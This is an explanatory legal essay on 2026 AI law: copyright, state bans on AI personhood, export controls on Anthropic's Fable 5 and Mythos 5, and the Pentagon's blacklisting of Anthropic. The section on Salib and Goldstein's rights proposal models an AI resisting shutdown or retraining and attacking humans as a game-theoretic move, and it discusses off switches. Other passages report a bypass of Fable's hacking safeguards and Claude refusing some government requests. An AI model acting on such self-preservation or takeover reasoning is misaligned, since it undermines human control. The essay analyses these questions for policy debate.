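The denial of copyright left Thaler unable to stop others from copying the picture made by his Creativity Machine, but it did not affect the machine, which had no use for a copyright. Thaler had given up the argument that he was the author, so the case doesn't settle how much a human must contribute for a work to be copyrighted. Under the ruling, text or images that a model produces entirely by itself may belong to nobody, and a developer can't claim a taking of a copyright it never had. Congress could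 change the rule because it comes from a statute.

### States that rule out AI personhood

Some legislatures want to prevent courts from ever treating AI systems as persons. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* adds Tennessee to the list and counts bills in twelve states. Utah's law also covers land, plants and bodies of water, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban marrying AI systems granting legal personhood*. Oklahoma's House passed a bill in March 2026 by 94 to 2. State representative Cody Maynard said AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would", according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*.

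Laws that deny AI systems legal personhood take no rights from those systems, which had none, and do not affect developers' own rights. Supporters' motives include religious belief, child safety and a wish to keep humans accountable for harm. Accountability is a good reason for now, because if a model were a legal person with no money, its developer could try to name it as the proper defendant and leave the victim without compensation.

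Ohio's House Bill 469, which was in committee in March 2026, would also declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law. Legislators can decide who may own property or sue, but not whether a machine feels anything, and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* rightly treats the declaration of nonsentience as the less wise half of the bill. A later legislature could repeal such laws, just as Montana's could repeal its Right to Compute Act, so The Regulatory Review overstates its complaint that they close the personhood question permanently.

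### The comparison with corporations

A legal person need not be human or conscious. A corporation can own land, sign contracts, sue, and claim freedom of speech, as xAI does. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes corporations as nonhuman agents whose goals often differ from everyone else's, but who still have legal rights to trade and hold property. If this is right, not being human is a poor reason on its own to refuse an AI system the right to make a contract.

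The analogy is much weaker for constitutional rights. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court protected corporate political spending partly because it saw a corporation as an association of citizens. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), it explained that the law gives corporations rights to protect the people who own, run and work for them. The people with a comparable stake in an AI system are its developer and users. They can already sue in their own names, so giving the system rights on their behalf would add little to their claims. Rights for the system's own sake would need some other justification.

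Corporate law shows that a legislature can grant personhood in parts. Corporations have speech and property rights but, since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), no privilege against self-incrimination. A legislature could in principle let an AI system own a bank account and still require it to open all its records to an inspector.

### A prisoner's dilemma between humans and AI

Salib and Goldstein want to give some AI systems rights in order to protect humans. The systems they have in mind have goals that partly conflict with human goals, can reason strategically, and are strong enough that either side could win a fight. Under current law such a system is property. Its owner has every reason to replace it, because a system that shares 40 percent of the owner's goals is worth less than one that shares 80 percent. The system can't achieve its own goals once replaced, so it has reason to resist, and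 police and soldiers would side with the owner.

The model is a game with two moves. For humans, "attack" means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it totally. For the AI, it means permanently stopping humans from pursuing their goals. The payoffs are illustrative units of value.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
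| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for it either way, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects to lose everything.

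Salib and Goldstein show that forbidding humans to delete the AI, while still letting them make it work for them, might produce a stable outcome worth 1,500 to the AI and 3,500 to humans. But this fails if a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI, leaving them with 2,999, which is less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. The AI would also doubt that humans would keep to the arrangement, since they would gain by breaking it.

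Contracts make both humans and AIs richer. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, while an attack is worth at most 5,000 and ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than an attack could yield. The AI would need property rights to keep what it earned, and tort rights so that humans could not threaten to destroy it to get better terms. A single treaty against fighting would be useless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

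These rights do not guarantee peace, because a side that expects an attack still does better to attack too. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting the rights early, before the systems are dangerous, to signal that humans intend to trade.

### Objections and replies

The figure of 1,667 trades does not account for later gains usually being worth less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just require more trades, but that is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, and a successful surprise attack still yields more. They could reply that with billions of trades a year, the discount on each would be tiny. They also acknowledge that the trading must have no fixed end, because otherwise each side would plan to attack just before the last trade.

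A more familiar worry is that humans will have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost work, so she pays an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI short of chips might pay humans to maintain its servers and save its computing time for something it values more. They concede that the argument fails if the AI is short of something humans also need. An AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve. This is a realistic possibility, since many data center disputes are already about electricity.

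Rights might also let an AI grow rich enough to win a war. Salib and Goldstein reply that conflict is practically certain without rights, so rights can at worst delay it, though they admit that a delayed war could be more destructive. But conflict is practically certain only because they start from a prisoner's dilemma, and they mention other models in which it isn't. If better training or security could keep a system under control, giving it money could create a new danger.

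Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have less religious violence today, and in a randomized trial, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence is about humans, who share needs and fears that an AI may lack. Even among humans the effect has limits, since Britain and Germany traded heavily before going to war in 1914.

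Their least convincing answer is to the objection that the rights would be hard to take back. They expect that people would override the rights after a frightening attack. That is probably true, but an AI capable of strategy would expect it too, and would trust the rights less.

### What a regulator would lose and gain

Suppose an agency orders a developer to delete a model that failed a safety test, and the developer agrees. Today the matter normally ends there. If the model had rights, it could object even if its developer didn't. Salib and Goldstein say an AI would need due process at least in contract, property and tort cases. They don't work out which constitutional claims it would have against a government, but an AI would have little reason to trade if officials could confiscate its property at will. A regulator would probably need to show a good reason and offer a hearing before destroying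 the model or seizing its assets.

In return, the regulator would gain penalties short of destruction. It could fine an AI that had money, and it could bar an AI that depended on contracts from making certain kinds. Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on duties, such as not improving its own abilities without human oversight and not buying weapons or political influence. They would require systems to keep logs of their computing and share copies of their weights. They also oppose giving AI any general right to privacy, to copy itself or to improve itself, so most audits and security rules would still be allowed.

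They would also keep the means of shutting AI systems down. Even an unreliable off switch makes an attack riskier for an AI. They even suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would presumably hurt an AI more than people. Such a system would sharply limit chip owners' property rights, and the developers who now object to export controls would surely object to it.

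### If some systems had interests

Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights does not depend on whether AI can feel anything. They prefer this because philosophers disagree about whether moral status requires consciousness, a capacity for pain and pleasure, or only desires, and nobody has a reliable test for machine consciousness. Anthropic calls its own model's moral status "deeply uncertain", as The Regulatory Review notes. Salib and Goldstein still accept that AI systems may come to matter morally, and they think the freedom to make its own bargains might serve such a system better than protections designed by humans guessing at what is good for it.

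Even if AI systems had moral status, the law would not have to make them legal persons. Cruelty laws protect animals, which cannot own property or make contracts. Utah could likewise forbid mistreating AI systems without repealing its statute, but Ohio's declaration that they are nonsentient for all purposes would be an obstacle to such a law.

If a system did have interests, restrictions that act on it directly, such as deleting it, rewriting its goals or making it work without pause, would most clearly need justifying to it. A limit on chip sales or a duty to publish a safety plan restricts companies, and would normally need justifying only to them. A cap on training leaves no system with a complaint, because the system it prevents never exists. It is less clear whether inspection would need justifying to the system. Salib and Goldstein suggest that denying an AI privacy may not wrong it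 if it does not value privacy for its own sake.

Even if a restriction on an AI system needs justifying, there can still be good reason for it. States imprison dangerous people after a fair trial, and strong evidence that a model could help cause an epidemic would be an excellent reason to stop running it, but a weaker reason to erase it. A regulator unsure whether a model has interests could order the developer to switch it off and store the weights securely. This would keep the decision reversible, though someone might steal the weights.

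## Export controls on code and on Anthropic's models

American export law covers software as well as weapons and chips. A company may need a federal licence before it sends controlled code abroad or shows it to a foreign employee in its own office. Programmers have argued since the 1990s that such rules require them to get permission to speak. The argument resurfaced in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export law to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models and the company switched both models off for everyone.

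### Encryption, DVDs and a burned draft card

In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption software as a controlled export. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a professor who wanted to publish the code for his encryption method challenged a rule that made him get a licence first. A divided Ninth Circuit panel sided with him. The majority distinguished source code, which programmers write and read, from object code, which computers run. It found that cryptographers use source code to state ideas precisely and to check each other's work, so it treated the licensing rule as a prior restraint and struck it down. It expressed no opinion on object code. The dissenting judge thought encryption source code was ultimately a tool for encrypting messages.

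In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another professor challenged the same rules because he wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use scores that most people can't read. But it also held that the government may consider what code does. The court did not decide whether the rules were valid, and sent the case back for the lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny.

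*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a man who posted a program for unlocking the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that even object code can be speech when one programmer uses it to inform another. But it upheld the federal ban on such programs because Congress had targeted their ability to unlock discs, not what a reader might learn from them.

The intermediate scrutiny in both cases derives from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. Under *O'Brien*, a law that burdens expression only incidentally stands if it meets four conditions:

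- the government has the power to make the law;
- the law serves an important interest;
- that interest is unrelated to suppressing expression;
- the law restricts expression no more than it needs to.

The draft card law passed because the government wanted men to keep their cards for administrative reasons, whatever they meant by burning them.

*Bernstein* is not binding precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the rehearing never took place. *Junger* binds federal courts in Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, and *Corley* binds those in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. A developer in California can cite the reasoning in all three cases, but none of them binds courts there.

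### Gun files in the Third Circuit

A newer ruling is less favourable to publishers of code. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, including a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in the state who is not a licensed or registered gun manufacturer. The company sued, and on February 12, 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, upheld the dismissal of its case. The opinion is reprinted with Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026).

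Judge Krause wrote that code can be speech but that courts can't assume it is. She rejected *Junger*'s comparison with a musical score, because every use of a score is expressive while some code only makes a machine do something. She noted that nobody has a free speech right to rob a bank, even though doing so may be an excellent way to teach bank robbery. A publisher must therefore show that the restricted use of its code communicates ideas. Courts should consider the code's technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything.

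The court didn't apply these factors to the gun files because the company's complaint listed file formats without explaining which files could program a printer or what a reader would learn from them. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add those details, but it declined. The court therefore did not find that gun files fall outside the First Amendment. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) suggests that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protection. That reading is generous, because a company must now prove that its code is expressive before the state has to justify restricting it.

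In August, Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment automatically covers code that communicates, as in *Junger*, or only with further proof. It also asked the Court to settle whether the case belongs in Texas. New Jersey at first declined to respond, but filed a response on November 25 after the Court requested one in September (US Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026). At the start of December, the Court had not said whether it would hear the case.

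The petition has a good argument that the Third and Sixth Circuits disagree, and a federal judge in Florida has already adopted the Third Circuit's factors. But the Third Circuit also faulted the company for not showing which of its files New Jersey bans. That defect would remain even if the Supreme Court preferred *Junger*, so the justices may wait for a case without it.

### Model weights as speech

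Model weights are harder to read than any of the code in these cases. A programmer could follow *Junger*'s source code line by line, but nobody can tell how a model will answer a question by reading the billions of numbers in its weights. Researchers can use special software to trace some of a model's behaviour to particular weights, and publishing the weights lets others check their work. But most people who download weights want to run or adapt the model.

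Under the Third Circuit's factors, a company that publishes the weights of a frontier model would probably fail to show that it is communicating ideas through them. The court compared code to aeronautical charts, which other courts have treated as products, like a compass and unlike a book about mushrooms. Weights resemble the charts. A teacher who published a tiny model with notes explaining how its weights add two numbers would have a much better claim, because she would be using the weights to explain something. Her notes would be speech even if the weights were not.

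*Junger* helps a developer less than *Corley* does, because programmers don't exchange ideas by writing weights. If object code is speech because a few experts can understand it, as in *Corley*, a developer can argue that weights are speech too, because experts with the right software can understand them. Mark and Scher's view that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights seems right for most commercial releases, but less so for research.

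Even if weights are speech, the government could defend restricting them under *O'Brien* by pointing to what they do when run. But unlike the encryption code and gun files in earlier cases, which scramble messages and guide printers, a language model mostly produces text. If the government restricts weights because the model can break into computers by itself, it is trying to prevent an act, as in *Corley*. But when the concern is that the model can explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the government is trying to keep information from readers, and a court might apply strict scrutiny, as it might to a ban on weapons instructions.

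The government's best argument for requiring permission before publication is that nobody can recall weights once others have copied them. A hosted model is different, because its developer can switch it off.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as hosted services on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was for the general public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

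Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards against hacking, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

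The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but exempted permanent residents. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The shutdown cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

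Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but Fable stayed offline. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, in which he said that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards for releasing the models.

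Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to future models that could affect national security. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, it also agreed to report malicious activity.

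### Did using Fable count as an export?

The June 12 letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that the department often sends such letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but calls the breadth of Anthropic's letter unprecedented.

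Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds that the department gave for its order. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation for items that might reach military intelligence services in listed countries, such as China and Russia. The regulation is a poor basis for the order, which also covered Canadians and Britons. The risk that a Chinese agent might use a Canadian's account is a weak reason to cover Canadians, because the agent might equally use an American's.

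Both grounds also require an export, which usually means sending controlled technology abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in San Francisco who gives a Canadian colleague the secret design of a controlled chip makes a deemed export to Canada. It is much less clear that Anthropic exports anything when the same colleague asks Fable to draft a contract.

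In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers three things the government might have meant to control. The last column of the table draws on his analysis and other lawyers' objections.

| Possible export | Who receives it | Fit with export law |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anthropic's own staff, not its customers | Good, but a control would mainly affect foreign employees |
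| Particular answers | Customers | Arguable for answers needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as a hacking tool |
| Any use of the hosted model | Customers | Poor, because they receive answers and not the model |

The letter was apparently aimed at the last of these. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a question and gets a reply never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code, so Anthropic has not released them. The department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Its old advice on renting out computing capacity, and the pending bill to give it power over remote access, also support this argument.

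The department's best reply involves distillation, in which a rival sends a model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers do this to Claude. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, access to the model starts to resemble a slow release of the technology. But as the *Harvard Law Review* essay points out, the deemed export rule excludes object code even though engineers can, with enough effort, work backwards from it to source code.

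Export rules also exempt technology and software that a company has already published. Anthropic's claim to this exemption is awkward because the company keeps its weights secret. But if the government argues that answering a customer's question releases Fable's technology, it implies that Anthropic had already released that technology to the general public. The government could reply that customers agree to limits on how they use the model, and that Mythos was never open to the public. A developer that posts its weights for anyone to download has a much stronger claim. But the department can narrow the exemption by writing a new rule, as it did in 2020 for gun files ready to load into a 3D printer, which remain controlled even when someone posts them online.

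Another exemption, for "informational materials" such as books and films, is unlikely to help. Congress attached it to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most economic sanctions, and the June 12 letter relied on a different law.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter made the government's position look weaker, because Lutnick cited a regulation about particular countries and named no controlled item that the models would help anyone make. A court might well have held that the department could control Fable's weights, and perhaps some of its answers, but not every use of the model.

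### Legion LegalTech's suit

Anthropic negotiated instead of challenging the order in court, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, uses Anthropic's models to make drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians who work in Canada. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the export statutes.

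The government lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case before any ruling. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, says in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the suit was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

Legion might have been able to continue its case. Courts normally dismiss a moot claim, but make an exception when the government could easily resume what it was doing. Lutnick withdrew the controls because of a new assessment of the risk, and kept the power to impose them again. Still, Legion had little to gain. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies, so Legion would have had to show that the order exceeded the department's powers or violated the Constitution. Even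 then, it would probably have received no money for the lost weeks.

Disputes over exporting code have often ended without a precedent. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed that posting its gun files might have been an unlicensed export. The company sued, a federal appeals court refused to suspend the rules while the case continued, and the two sides settled in 2018. The government later moved control of such files to the Commerce Department. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (Pitman, 2023), a federal judge dismissed the company's remaining challenge to the old rules as moot. Anthropic and Legion likewise got their access back without a precedent that would protect them from another letter.

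### Prior restraint

A licensing rule for speech is a prior restraint, which courts allow only with strict safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state that licenses films must decide quickly and go to court promptly to justify any ban. *Is Code Protected Speech?*, an article on the gun-file litigation, makes a related point about licensing schemes that give officials unchecked discretion. The June 12 order applied "until further notice", and the government did not have to defend it before a judge. If letting people use Fable is speech, the order was almost certainly invalid.

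That depends largely on the unsettled question of whether a chatbot's answers are speech. Anthropic's American customers have the best claim, as listeners. Foreigners in the United States generally have free speech rights too, but the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) that foreigners abroad have no constitutional rights.

The government would say that it was controlling a hacking tool and that any effect on expression was incidental. This argument is strong for Mythos, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. It is weaker for Fable, which people also used to write essays and contracts. *O'Brien* still requires that a law restrict no more expression than it needs to, and the order stopped every use of Fable by foreigners because of one weakness that a new filter largely fixed.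 The government could add that it never told Anthropic to cut off Americans, but Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and no way to check nationality, so it could not lawfully have done anything else.

The closest precedent on dangerous technical information is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). A federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government abandoned the case after a newspaper published similar information, because the ban could no longer keep it secret. Anthropic made a comparable argument about Fable, saying that other public models could find the same software flaws.

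### Notice and a hearing

Due process does not always require a hearing before the government acts. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let officials destroy spoiled poultry first and face a lawsuit afterwards. If the Commerce Department honestly feared an imminent cyberattack, it could probably also act against Anthropic before holding a hearing.

The government would still have to give the company an explanation soon afterwards. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the government had ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farms near a naval training site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that Ralls had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, even though the case involved national security. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter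 gave no details of the concern and that officials had supplied evidence only verbally.

*Ralls* is an imperfect match because the company in that case already owned the wind farms, whereas nobody owns the government's permission to export. Anthropic could reply that it needed no permission when it sold access to Fable, and that the order interrupted existing contracts. At a minimum, it should have received written reasons and a chance to answer them within days. Its talks with the department gave it some chance to answer, but it had to persuade the same officials who had issued the order.

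Legion's claim to a hearing was weaker. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that residents of a nursing home had no right to a hearing before the government stopped paying the home for their care, even though they might have to move. The government had acted against the home and harmed the residents only indirectly. A court could likewise find that the government acted against Anthropic and harmed its customers only indirectly.

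### The safety case and the charge of arbitrariness

Rozenshtein summarises the government's account, given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had shown that Fable's safeguards could fail, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the failure could make a cyber weapon usable, and he presented the export order as a last resort.

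There was a reasonable case for a short pause. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos, and Anthropic admits that someone will probably find a way past all of them eventually. Officials who learned of a partial failure could not immediately know whether it would lead to a larger one. The Next Web also mentions anonymously sourced reports that officials feared a group linked to China might exploit the failure.

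Anthropic's evidence made a longer ban hard to justify. The company says it tested eight other models, some much weaker than Fable, and all eight could reproduce the only attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. It also says that government researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The government published no evidence against either claim during the dispute.

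Critics also asked why the government had singled out Anthropic. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

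The evidence suggests bias but does not prove it. In June the administration also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of users, so its concern about powerful models extended beyond Anthropic. OpenAI received a request while Anthropic faced a threat of prosecution, but if Sacks is right, Anthropic had already refused a request.

The choice of export law is easier to criticise. The order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while barring Britain's AI testers and Anthropic's own foreign engineers, who might have helped to fix the problem. A power to suspend a dangerous model for all users would have suited the stated danger better. Anthropic says the government should have such a power, under a statute with a fair and transparent process. No such statute existed in June. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order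 that created a voluntary review of new models and stated that it imposed no licensing requirement.

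## The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

The federal government had already tried to restrict Anthropic's business in 2026 before it issued the export order. In February the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models without two limits in the company's usage policy. When Anthropic refused, the government ended federal use of its products and told military contractors to stop dealing with it. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning almost everything it asked for in California in August and losing in Washington in September.

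### Two limits on military use

According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision.

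That autumn the Pentagon demanded access to Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing law. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said that no vendor would have a veto over the military. He had a serious point, because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive.

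On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The government then took three steps:

- On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some.
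- About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".
- On March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, Section 3252 of the military code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

Anthropic estimated that these measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

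### Judge Lin's finding of retaliation

The First Amendment forbids officials to punish people for protected speech, even by withholding something they had no right to receive, such as a government contract. In the Ninth Circuit, someone who alleges retaliation must show three things:

- they engaged in protected activity;
- the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from continuing;
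- the protected activity was a substantial motivating factor in the response.

The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway.

On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic without a trial because she found no real dispute about the important facts. The government argued that the case involved only contract negotiations, not speech. Lin answered that Amodei's essay, interview and public statement discussed how far the government should use AI for surveillance and war, which is plainly a matter of public concern. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter others from speaking.

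The remaining question was the government's motive. In posts the day after Amodei's refusal, Hegseth used his announcement to attack Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology", and Trump called it a "radical left, woke company". The only risk analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

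Officials also did not behave as if they feared sabotage. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The government's best reply was that Anthropic's refusal would have led to the same measures even if Amodei had not spoken publicly. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and Hegseth demanded a contract term in his ultimatum but did not demand that the company stay silent. Lin noted that the limits had been in force for two years before anyone called them a supply-chain risk. She also cited a court filing in which the government said it would fear tampering whatever the contract allowed. The filing is weaker evidence, because lawyers wrote it months later and it does not show what Hegseth would have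 done in February if Anthropic had signed.

Hegseth's order to contractors is harder to explain as a response to the refusal. The Pentagon could have dealt with an unsuitable supplier by ending its contract. Barring a company that makes army boots from using Claude in its accounts department does not protect any weapons system. The government conceded that no statute authorised the order. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told Lin that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

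When the government acts as an employer or customer, courts give it more freedom and weigh its practical needs against the speaker's rights. Lin thought this more lenient test did not apply, because a boycott regulates other companies' business. She held that Anthropic would win even under that test.

### A liberty interest in avoiding official blacklisting

Anthropic also argued that the government had denied it due process. To win, it first had to show that it had lost liberty or property. No company has a right to a federal contract, and damage to reputation alone is not enough. But under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, the government deprives a person of a form of liberty when it both publicly discredits them and takes away a legal right or status.

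The leading example is *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971). A Wisconsin law let officials post the names of excessive drinkers and forbid anyone to sell them alcohol, and the Supreme Court held that a person was entitled to a hearing first. Lin found that the government had likewise injured Anthropic in two ways, by calling it an adversary of the United States and by taking away its right to compete for federal work on the same terms as other companies.

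This is one of the few ways the Constitution still protects a company's freedom to do business, but it entitles the company only to notice and a chance to respond, not to a contract. Courts also recognise a liberty interest when official stigma largely shuts someone out of a chosen trade. Lin did not decide whether Anthropic could rely on that theory, which would have been harder to prove for a company with so many private customers.

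A hearing might well have changed the result. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version first. The government stopped relying on Michael's claim during the lawsuit. Lin accepted that officials may sometimes act before giving notice, for example when a suspected terrorist group could move its money, but she saw no such urgency here. The six-month phase-out supports her view, since officials who expected imminent sabotage would hardly have kept using the software that long.

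Lin held that the designation also violated Section 3252. That statute concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. Hegseth had also failed to explain why milder measures would not work, and the wrong official had written the risk assessment. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin's ruling allows the Pentagon to lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic and choose another supplier.

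### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Companies must challenge FASCSA designations directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while it considered the case. It gave more weight to the military's control over its AI supply during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

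FASCSA defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave "manipulate" a neutral dictionary meaning of skilfully arranging, operating or controlling. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant.

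Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fears. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, two of his reasons were that Claude had refused some requests from government users and that a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. He wrote that a defense system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" when needed.

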